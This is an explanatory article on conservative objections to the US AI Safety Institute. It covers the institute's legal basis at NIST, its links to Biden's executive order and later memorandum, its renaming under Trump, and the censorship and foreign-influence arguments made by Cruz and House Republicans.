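# Conservative objections to a federal AI safety institute

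## What was the AI Safety Institute, and who objected to it?

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office that tested advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. The Commerce Department announced it on November 1, 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies wide-ranging instructions on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In between, some Republicans, above all Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, fought an effort to make the institute permanent that other Republicans helped lead.

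### An agency that cannot make rules

The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, a physical science laboratory, and took its present name in 1988. It had 3,400 employees in late 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), and about as many guest researchers and students. Its scientists set the country's standards for weights and measures. They have also created a standard for DNA profiling, examined steel from the fallen World Trade Center and worked for decades on bias in facial recognition software. The agency therefore had experience with AI before ChatGPT made the technology a political subject in late 2022.

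NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot issue rules that companies must obey. A federal agency can bind private firms only where Congress has given it that power, and the functions Congress gave NIST are to do research, develop test methods and support voluntary standards that industry reaches by consensus (Justia, *2024 U.S. Code*, 2024). A 1995 law added the job of coordinating the government's technical standards work with the private sector's, but NIST has no control over other agencies' standards work (StandardsPortal, *U.S. Standards System*). NIST's main document on AI before the institute existed, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, offers advice on managing AI risks, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty from NIST.

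"Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," the legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told News From The States. But a legislature or regulator can copy voluntary guidance into a binding rule. Cruz had this possibility in mind when he complained, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported, that Biden's order put NIST in charge of guiding other agencies and private industry toward "standards by which to regulate AI".

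### What the institute did

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the founding of the new office in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The office was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study the risks of new systems.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out a fuller plan in May 2024. The department said there were no standard ways to measure frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and that methods for testing them were immature. The institute would therefore test these models itself, write guidelines for evaluating them and reducing their risks, and carry out research. It would also work with similar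 bodies abroad, including the UK AI Safety Institute.

Two pieces of voluntary guidance from July 2024 matter for the later dispute. The Generative AI Profile, a companion to NIST's framework, lists the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content, and suggests responses to each. A draft on "dual-use foundation models" covers misuse of general-purpose models powerful enough to help someone do serious harm.

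The institute also ran a consortium through which AI developers, companies that use AI, universities and civil society groups contributed to its guidelines. The consortium had more than 200 members when Raimondo launched it in February 2024 and approximately 280 by that October, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). These members were outside organizations, and the institute itself was a small part of NIST. Its critics singled out the $10 million it received from a federal fund for technology upgrades.

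Elizabeth Kelly, previously a White House economic policy adviser, became the institute's first director in February 2024. Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist, became chief technology officer. Raimondo added five people that spring, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives their backgrounds. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had run a research team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had founded a nonprofit that works to keep future AI systems in line with human interests. He was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that could threaten national security. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, held degrees in anthropology and had managed research programs at two federal agencies, one for defense and one for intelligence. The others were Mara Quintero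 Campbell (operations), Rob Reich (relations with civil society) and Mark Latonero (international work).

Opponents used these appointments to argue against the institute. They cited Christiano's public estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, and the presence of "cultural anthropologists" with little experience of technology. The second criticism fits the leadership team poorly, because Russell is the only anthropologist among the five and had directed an AI division at the University of Southern California.

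### Testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a company would give the institute access to each major new model before and after its public release. The two would study how to measure the model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute and the UK AI Safety Institute would then suggest safety improvements to the company. None of the announced terms let the institute delay a release or require a change. By the end of October 2024, the institute had completed its first test of a model before release.

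The Commerce Department used compulsory powers over AI developers in the same period, but these were separate from the institute's testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntarily. Under Biden's order, the department invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency authority over industry, to make developers of the most powerful systems report their safety test results. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made those reports quarterly.

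In October 2024, a national security memorandum from Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing.

### Why supporters wanted a law

Congress authorizes, or codifies, a government body by passing a law that gives it a legal basis. The institute had no such basis, since the Commerce Department had created it at Biden's direction. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored authorization, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the department could change the institute's scope or abolish it without asking Congress.

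Two bills would have closed this gap by authorizing the institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one, the Future of AI Innovation Act, by voice vote on July 31, 2024, over Cruz's opposition. The House bill was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Neither would have made the institute a licensing authority. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the committee, described the Senate bill as codifying an office that wrote voluntary guidelines and tests. Authorization would have prevented a later administration from ending the institute without Congress.

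The approaching election made this urgent. Earlier in July the Republican Party had adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order, and a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. On October 21, 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, asked congressional leaders to authorize the institute before the end of the year. More than 60 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the ITI and ARI (2024) letter. After Donald Trump won in November, supporters looked for a larger bill to which they could attach the measure before the session ended. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* named the annual defense bill as one possibility. Congress adjourned without authorizing the institute.

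The main dates run as follows:

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 1, 2023: The Commerce Department announces the institute.
- February 2024: Kelly becomes director, and the consortium begins work.
- July 2024: The Republican platform promises to repeal the order. The Senate Commerce Committee approves a bill to authorize the institute.
- August 29, 2024: The institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
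- November 5, 2024: Trump wins the presidential election.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order. Later that week, as Fortune (2025) reported, he signs an AI order of his own.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces that the institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The objections and the people who made them

Republican critics argued that the institute lacked legitimacy because it came from an executive order, which they meant to repeal, rather than from Congress. They also argued that "AI safety" covered matters such as misinformation and bias, so a government AI safety office would end up influencing what AI systems and their users may say. Finally, they argued that the largest AI companies wanted the institute because it would shield them from smaller competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which rules or agencies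 come to serve the companies they are meant to oversee.

Cruz raised all three objections. He was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 and became its chairman in January 2025, which gave him a say over any bill to authorize the institute. MeriTalk reported that at the July 2024 committee vote he called it "a radical AI Safety Institute" and said that White House political officials and people from the big technology companies ran it. His prepared remarks for that day, which the committee published as *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, focus on capture. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by chairman Jim Jordan of Ohio, pressed the objection about speech. JD Vance, then a senator and soon to be vice president, told a Senate hearing that too much regulation would help established technology companies and not startups.

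The free-market groups cared most about legality and competition. Paul Winfree, president of the Economic Policy Innovation Center and a White House budget official in Trump's first term, raised both concerns in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024). Technology companies had asked Congress to codify the institute a week earlier, and he took their enthusiasm as evidence against it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market organization, objected to Biden's method. He said in R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree".

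Winfree attacked the institute by name, but several of the other criticisms had related targets. Thierer criticized Biden's executive order. So did the Republican Party (2024) in its platform, whose short passage on AI does not mention the institute. Cruz's fullest statement on censorship is a letter of November 21, 2024 to Attorney General Merrick Garland, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). It mostly concerns the UK AI Safety Institute and a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Cruz thought should register as a foreign agent. The American institute comes up because the Centre belonged to its consortium. Even a sound argument against Biden's order or a British agency needs a further step to count against an office at NIST that wrote voluntary guidance.

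Some of the hostility was to the word "safety". Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote in November 2024 that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as "a progressive cultural cause" or as another attempt at censorship by large technology companies. He also thought a Republican administration would find it easier than a Democratic one to work on major AI risks, and he told Bloomberg Government that NIST had plenty of admirers in both parties.

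The bills' sponsorship supported his claim. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote the Senate version with Cantwell, and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi also sponsored it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the House version with Democrat Ted Lieu. When the new administration weighed staff cuts at NIST in February 2025, Young and two other Republican senators, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Jerry Moran of Kansas, resisted gutting the institute, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

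## Did the institute depend on Biden's executive order?

The AI Safety Institute did not need Executive Order 14110 to exist, and it was still there after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It did take much of its early agenda from the order, though not its testing of frontier models. Cruz and other critics overstated the connection by treating the institute as part of the order, so that anyone who rejected the order had reason to reject the institute too. The two were closely linked politically, largely because Biden's own officials presented them together.

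### The case against making it permanent

Congress never voted on the order or the institute. Opponents argued that it therefore should not pass a law that would keep the institute open after Republicans had repealed the order.

At the committee vote on July 31, 2024, Cruz complained that the bill would write into law both a radical institute and the "authorities and directions" NIST had received from Biden, according to MeriTalk. The committee had rejected his attempts to undo the order by amendment, including one to repeal it. In prepared remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he complained more broadly about the administration's "executive actions" and about companies that applauded the government for creating "a new bureaucracy".

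The Republican Party had adopted its platform earlier that month, with two sentences on AI in the chapter on the economy. In them, the party promises to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accuses Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. It would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had already told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel the order on his first day back in office, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

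Some of this is a complaint about procedure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute faulted Biden for trying to "go at it alone on AI policy". But that is an odd reason to oppose a bill, since passing it would have given the institute Congress's approval. Cruz's opposition makes more sense as a complaint about the content of Biden's policy. A law would have outlasted the order, and in July 2024 the country was about to vote on whether to keep Biden's policies. Whether this was a good reason to oppose the institute depends on how much of the institute came from the order.

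### What Biden told NIST to do

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages, and most of its instructions go to other agencies. NIST's main assignment is in section 4.1. Biden gave the agency 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to do the following:

- write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI;
- write a similar companion to its guidance on secure software development;
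- start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, with an emphasis on dual-use foundation models;
- help to provide test environments, together with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

NIST also had smaller jobs, which were to work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA, advise agencies on a mathematical method of protecting personal data, and develop tools to help agencies manage the risks of their own AI. The commerce secretary had to report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content and plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad.

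This guidance was voluntary, but two other provisions linked NIST's work to actual or planned requirements, which gives some support to Cruz's complaint that NIST was developing standards for regulators to use. Section 4.2 had the Commerce Department require safety test reports from developers, including the results of red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until the department set its own threshold, this duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order did not set a score that a model had to reach. Section 4.3 told the Homeland Security Department to work the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then told White House officials to coordinate steps toward making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. Biden did therefore plan to turn some NIST advice into rules, but that advice was a framework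 NIST had published before the institute existed.

The order never names the institute, though it sets up a White House AI Council, an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the Homeland Security Department, and an AI task force at the health department. The closest it comes to mentioning the institute is a statement of principle that safe AI requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems before use. On the day Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce described its new duties in a press release that covers NIST and three other bureaus but doesn't mention the institute.

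Cruz's phrase "authorities and directions" is therefore half right. Biden's order gave NIST directions but no new authority, and section 13 leaves every agency's legal powers as they were. A president can delegate to an agency powers that Congress has given him. Biden did this elsewhere in the order, letting the commerce secretary use the president's emergency economic powers to make rules for cloud computing companies, but he delegated no comparable powers to NIST.

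NIST's authority to work on AI standards also predated the order. Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 on January 1, 2021, and the act added a section on AI standards to NIST's governing law, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This answers the claim that NIST had no legal authority to work on AI, but it does not show that Congress supported the institute, which did not yet exist.

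### How the institute began

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute while Raimondo was in Britain with Vice President Kamala Harris for an international AI safety summit. The headline said the department was acting at "the Direction of President Biden". According to the text, the department would establish the institute through NIST to "support the responsibilities assigned to the Department of Commerce" under the order. That wording describes the institute as a way to carry out the order, not as something the order created. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) of the same day likewise presented Harris's announcements in Britain as new initiatives that "build upon" the order.

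Reporters often wrote, mistakenly, that the order itself created the institute. MeriTalk said the order established it, and NOTUS said Biden created it "by an executive order". The mistake mattered because it suggested that repealing the order would abolish the institute, and NOTUS reported that Trump's promise of repeal could put the institute's future in jeopardy. The institute was in jeopardy because no statute established it, and it would have been even if the order had survived.

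Paul Winfree charged in National Review that the administration had created an "unlawful" agency. The department had gathered staff inside an agency it already ran, to do research and write advice of a kind that Congress had allowed that agency to produce. That seems lawful, as long as the institute stuck to voluntary work. Winfree would have had a much better case if the institute had started issuing orders to companies.

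### Which of its work came from the order

A comparison of the main work of NIST and the institute with the order gives a mixed result.

| Work | Closest provision in the order |
|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (July 2024) | Section 4.1 asks for this document almost by name |
| Draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models (July 2024) | Section 4.1 asks for guidelines on managing the safety of these models |
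| Test environments for researchers | Section 4.1 asks for them |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Section 4.5 asks for a report and then guidance |
| Cooperation with similar bodies abroad | Section 11 asks for international work on AI standards, without mention of safety institutes |
| Consortium of outside organizations | None, beyond a general request to consider outside views |
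| Testing of frontier models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | None; section 4.1 asks for benchmarks and guidance on evaluation |

The written guidance follows the order closely, down to the month of publication. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* describes a bill that would authorize the institute and create test environments with the national laboratories. Biden had also asked for test environments. Cruz had a case on this point, because a senator who disliked the order's agenda could fairly object to seeing parts of it in a bill, even if the bill's sponsors thought those parts were harmless.

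His description does not fit the institute's testing of frontier models. Under the order, AI developers were to do the red-teaming, NIST was to tell them how to do it well, and the Commerce Department was to collect the results. The Energy Department had to develop its own tools for evaluating models for nuclear, biological and other threats. Biden did not tell NIST to obtain unreleased models from companies and test them itself. The institute took on that job in its May 2024 plan, and it became the institute's most distinctive activity.

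The institute's funding was also weakly connected to the order. The $10 million that critics singled out came from the Technology Modernization Fund, and Biden had asked the fund's board in section 10.1 of the order to consider prioritizing AI projects for at least a year. The board was free to decline, and Congress had created the fund well before the order. Still, the institute would have had less need for a one-off grant if it had had its own line in the budget.

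### What the October 2024 memorandum added

Biden gave the institute a testing mandate in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which he signed on October 24, only a year after the institute opened and less than two weeks before the election. The memorandum opens by saying that it fulfills section 4.8 of the order, which had asked for a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI and on the dangers of AI in the hands of adversaries. It also covers civilian testing and names the institute repeatedly.

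The White House made the institute the main contact for AI developers and set it a schedule. Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate building other models that could do these things. In the same period, the institute had to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing such risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks for abilities such as science, mathematics and coding. It also had to report to the president every year on its test results and whether companies' fixes had worked.

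Any other agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems now had to send the institute the results within 30 days. The Energy Department kept the lead on nuclear risks, and the institute had no part in judging whether a model was suitable for the government's own national security use.

The order had NIST write guidance for tests run by others, while the memorandum put an office of NIST in charge of testing on the government's behalf, though the testing stayed voluntary. The memorandum understates this change when it describes these instructions as consistent with the "broader taskings" in the order while making agencies' roles clearer. It also called for testing to address, where appropriate, risks to civil rights and civil liberties, including discrimination, bias and freedom of expression. That was unlikely to reassure Republicans who already distrusted the institute's idea of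 safety.

The 180 days ran out on April 22, 2025, so most of the work would fall to whoever won the 2024 presidential election.

### What happened when Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with many other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement that directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). This review would have been unnecessary if revocation alone had undone that work.

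Revoking the order ended the president's instructions, such as the one telling the Commerce Department to make AI developers report their safety tests. It did not repeal NIST's powers under the law or dissolve the institute, which the department had set up. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had never needed the order to be valid. The institute carried on under the new administration, which renamed it in June 2025, so the order cannot have been its legal foundation.

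Biden's memorandum, however, was separate from the order and stayed in force for more than 16 months after the order ended. During that time the institute, and then the renamed center, still had a presidential mandate on paper. Its survival in early 2025 therefore does not settle whether it could survive without any instructions from Biden.

A better test came on June 5, 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old document had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military too dependent on single suppliers. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention NIST or the center, and it is not addressed to the commerce secretary. Both of Biden's directives were now gone, but the center kept operating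 without a statute of its own. Later that month, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

By then the center was as much Trump's as the institute had been Biden's. Trump's Commerce Department could have closed it at any point and chose to keep it. Its survival does not refute the supporters' warning about an office without a statute, because the people in charge kept it after finding a use for it.

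### The political tie

Even if the legal tie between the order and the institute was weak, Biden's officials publicly presented the two as closely connected. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* states that the institute was established at Biden's direction to support work under his "landmark Executive Order". In remarks prepared for the institute's November 2023 workshop, the speaker credited Biden's signing of the order with helping to launch the effort (NIST, 2023).

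The choice of director strengthened the impression that the institute depended on Biden's executive order. When Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, the Department of Commerce published a tribute from Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser. Brainard called Kelly "a key contributor to the design and implementation" of the order and was delighted that she would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI". Brainard meant this as praise, but a Republican senator could have cited it as evidence that the institute was tied to Biden. In October 2024, while the bills to authorize the institute were still waiting in Congress, the department marked the order's first anniversary with a list of what it had done since the signing, and put the institute first.

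The objection found an audience largely because the administration was itself advertising the connection Cruz drew between the institute and Biden's order. But this association was a weaker reason to vote against the institute than the overlap in their agendas, because a new president can replace a director and stop praising an old order without closing the office. A law could even have loosened the tie, because Congress would have defined the institute's tasks itself instead of relying on Biden's order.

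## Why did Cruz and House Republicans call AI safety a route to censorship?

Cruz and the Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee feared that officials would use "AI safety" to make AI models withhold lawful speech without Congress passing a law against it. They thought the Biden administration had already suppressed posts on social media this way. NIST has no power over companies, but that does not answer their objection, because they believed social media companies had given in to officials who had no legal power over posts either. However, many steps separate a government document from a model's refusal to answer a question, and the critics had good evidence for the early steps but very little for the later ones.

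Cruz and House Republicans made this argument in two documents soon after the 2024 election. Cruz's letter of November 21 to Attorney General Garland, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, is about speech as well as foreign agents. On December 18, Jordan's committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government released the staff report *Censorship's Next Frontier*. Cruz had already made the argument in September, in a letter to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had advised the White House on Biden's order.

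### From a safety standard to a silent model

Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. Officials and their advisers define AI safety to include disinformation and bias.
2. These terms are vague, so the people who apply them can stretch them to cover opinions they dislike.
3. A standards agency writes the terms into guidance, and officials come to expect companies to follow it.
4. Companies comply because they fear what the government might otherwise do to them.
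5. Their models then withhold lawful speech.

Cruz wrote to Garland that "some technocrats and academics" see severe risks to safety, by which they mean "disinformation," "bias and underrepresentation," and "risks to the environment." His footnote cites the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with British government backing; a Virginia Tech news article about fake news sites; and a Brookings Institution summary of a Senate hearing. None of these comes from the institute. Bengio's report also covers cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but Cruz mentions none of these risks, which makes AI safety seem to be mostly about policing opinions.

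Cruz had better evidence from the Commerce Department, which had listed speech among the risks of AI. Its press release on the Generative AI Profile, which he quotes, includes "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content" among the outputs that developers should guard against.

The complaint about vagueness is the strongest part of the argument. In the RAND letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, Cruz objected that the administration was citing "the same amorphous 'harms'" for AI as it had for social media. Testers can agree fairly easily on whether a model has explained how to make a nerve agent, but less easily on whether it has spread misinformation about a pandemic, since the evidence changes and officials have a stake in the answer.

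The critics' favorite example is the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Platforms removed some posts about it in 2021, but the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA have since come to favor it, with low or moderate confidence. In *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a Senate Commerce Committee report released in the fall of 2025, Cruz's staff also pointed to the word "malinformation," which federal officials had used for factual information used out of context to mislead or harm. The term gives officials wide discretion because it lets them object to true statements as well as false ones.

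Cruz gave less evidence that companies come to be expected to follow guidance. He told Garland that safety advocates wanted enforceable standards that would let "unelected bureaucrats" oversee developers. He also wrote that NIST's draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models "is expected to act as a regulatory framework" for companies. He did not say who expected this, and his footnote cites only the draft and the section of Biden's order that called for it.

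In the RAND letter, Cruz went further, claiming that developers would have to report how well their models conformed to "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards", although the order set no passing score. He could have made the more modest point that a company that must send the government its results on a test the government designed has some reason to want good results, even if no rule requires them.

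That reason is stronger if the company depends on the government in other ways. The largest AI developers sell to federal agencies and some face antitrust cases, so their executives may decide that a dispute over a chatbot's answers isn't worth having. This part of the argument does not require an explicit threat, but it is hard to test from outside because a company that gives in quietly looks the same as one that agreed with the guidance all along.

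Cruz offers no evidence that models went on to withhold lawful speech. He told Garland that Biden's order set out a plan to "determine what content Americans can see and share", but he cites the whole order rather than a specific passage. In his two letters, he doesn't name any answer that a model refused to give, or any model that a company changed, because of something NIST or the institute had written.

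The RAND letter does contain one real proposal for government control of AI speech. In an April 2024 paper on generative AI and false information, RAND researchers suggested that the federal government consider "requirements for basic content moderation regimes", which could include rules on training data or filters on user inputs and model outputs. They also warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Cruz could reasonably tell his colleagues that people close to the administration were considering such controls. But RAND was an outside organization offering Congress a list of options, and the bills to authorize the institute contained no such requirement, at least as their sponsors described them.

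### The social media precedent

The critics argued that if officials had pressed social media companies to remove lawful posts, they would do the same to AI companies once they had a pretext and a channel.

They told the history in two parts, the first about the White House. In May 2024 Jordan's investigators accused Biden's aides of a monthslong campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon censor books, videos and posts. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies by the end of 2021 in ways "directly responsive" to the administration's criticism.

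The second part concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a branch of the Department of Homeland Security that has no connection with CAISI despite the similar initials. Cruz told Garland that CISA had used "the same concerns" about misinformation to justify censoring Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic, and he cited a Fox News article about Jordan's findings. In the next sentence, which begins "As we now know," he cited a post by Elon Musk to the effect that politicians who want to stop misinformation really want to stop people from contradicting their lies.

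*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which his staff wrote the next year, gave a much fuller account. It described how CISA met regularly with technology companies, passed on complaints about particular posts (which the agency called "switchboarding"), tried to build a portal for such reports and worked through nonprofit partners. CISA later set up a team for misinformation, disinformation and malinformation that dealt with Americans' posts as well as foreign ones. When the committee asked what law allowed this, neither CISA nor its parent department could name one.

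CISA's history explains why the institute's modest powers did not reassure Republicans like Cruz. Both houses of Congress passed the bill creating CISA unanimously in 2018, and Trump signed it. The agency's job was to protect government networks and infrastructure such as power grids from attack, but by their account it was helping to get posts taken down within two years. By this reasoning, if a popular technical agency could move that far beyond its original job, an institute with a vaguer subject could too, and an act of Congress would make it harder to close.

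The companies' statements, which Cruz's staff printed at the back of the report, do not fully support the claim of censorship. Meta wrote that "our content moderation decisions are our own". Google denied partnering with CISA on moderation and said that officials generally had not raised individual posts at the meetings. Yahoo recalled hearing from CISA about ransomware and other cybersecurity threats. Reddit said its contacts had never concerned content on the site, and Wikimedia's staff recalled having coffee with an official and listening at some meetings.

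These companies had an interest in looking independent, but their statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that CISA dictated what they removed. Meta also dealt with the agency under both Trump and Biden, and CISA passed on complaints about the 2020 election while Trump was president, although the report blames the Biden administration on its cover.

The case against the White House is stronger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in August 2024 that the administration had pressured his company to censor content about COVID-19. Cruz's staff also cite this statement, which supports the charge that officials pressured a company, but not that CISA did.

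In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the people suing over this pressure lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law. Jordan disagreed with the ruling and said in the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Statement on Murthy v. Missouri Supreme Court Ruling* (2024) that his investigators had uncovered "a censorship campaign in violation of the First Amendment". Cruz quoted the dissent when he wrote to RAND of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". Others reject much of this history. The technology site Techdirt, in *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026), called some of the premises behind Cruz's later bill "silly and nonsensical", though it liked the bill itself.

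Even if the critics' account is accurate, the CISA precedent shows only that officials may misuse informal contact with companies. CISA had passed along complaints about specific people's posts. Cruz did not accuse anyone at the institute of doing anything comparable, and NIST's guidance does not deal with individual users. The comparison is a fair warning about how agencies can change, but it is not evidence of what the institute did.

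### Two ways to censor with AI

Jordan's staff distinguished between two kinds of AI censorship. In the first, a government or platform uses AI to find and suppress posts faster than human moderators could. In the second, officials influence what a model learns and what it will say. Representative Harriet Hageman objected to both in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, arguing that taxpayers were funding the tools of an AI censorship regime while the government sought control over AI.

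House Republicans had documents showing that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had paid for projects to detect and counter false information online. In February 2024, Jordan's investigators described the projects as AI-powered "censorship and propaganda tools". Cruz's staff separately counted more than a hundred grants for research on misinformation between 2021 and 2023, worth over $66 million. One grant gave $5 million to the University of Wisconsin for a "digital dashboard" that would show public officials which false claims were spreading, so that they could correct them.

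People can disagree about whether correcting a claim amounts to censoring it. Either way, the grant money came from NSF, so the grants are not evidence about the institute. Only the second half of the complaint concerns the institute.

The December report ended with four recommendations:

- The government should stay out of companies' decisions about algorithms and training data where these concern alleged misinformation or bias.
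- It should not fund research related to censorship.
- It should not work with foreign governments on AI rules that lead to censorship.
- It should avoid needless AI regulation, which would give officials leverage over companies.

The first and third would have affected the institute most, because NIST's advice on bias does concern training data and the institute worked closely with its British counterpart. None of the four would have stopped it from testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A lawmaker could have accepted all of them and still voted to authorize the institute, as long as the law barred it from working on misinformation and bias.

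Jordan was still looking for proof of pressure on AI companies after the report came out. In March 2025 he wrote to 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, to learn "how and to what extent" officials had coerced or colluded with them. The request was sensible, but it suggests that he did not yet have the answer when his staff warned about the government's attempt to control AI.

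Although members bickered at the subcommittee's February 2024 hearing on AI, the R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* found concern in both parties that a White House might pressure technology companies over speech. Democrats could easily imagine a Republican president doing it. Seen this way, the argument is more about any channel between government and AI developers than about the Biden administration's idea of safety.

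### Cruz's charge of foreign influence

In the Garland letter, Cruz added his own claim that Europeans were bringing their speech rules to the United States through AI safety. He cited the EU's 2024 AI Act, which includes "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the risks of AI. He also noted that the EU had used another technology law against Musk's platform X over alleged misinformation. Cruz argued that if Americans aligned their AI policies with Europe's, they would get Europe's censorship as well.

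As evidence of alignment, he listed several recent events:

- In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to bring their methods for evaluating AI models closer together.
- In September the administration signed the first international treaty on AI, along with the EU and ten other parties by Cruz's count.
- The EU had opened an office in San Francisco, and the UK AI Safety Institute was about to do the same.
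- The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies like the American one, held its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

Cruz complained that the administration had acted without explicit direction from Congress, had not shown Congress the agreement with Britain, and had not sent the treaty to the Senate. Lawmakers could fairly ask to see the agreement. But the failure to send the treaty counts against his larger claim, because a treaty that needed the Senate's consent could not bind the country without it.

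Cruz also treated Britain and the EU as though they had one policy, but Britain had left the EU and was not covered by the AI Act. He called the UK AI Safety Institute Britain's "AI regulator", but it was a research and testing body with no regulatory powers. The speech rules he described were therefore not those of the American institute's closest foreign partner. He had stronger grounds for concern about speech in Britain generally. In 2025 he cited a newspaper's figure of more than 12,000 arrests a year there for speech-related offenses, but he did not connect any of them to AI safety testing.

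Cruz's most specific accusation was that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). This law requires anyone who carries out political activities in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organization, to register with the Justice Department and disclose the work. Acting on a principal's behalf means acting at its request or under its direction or control, and can include activities that the principal largely finances.

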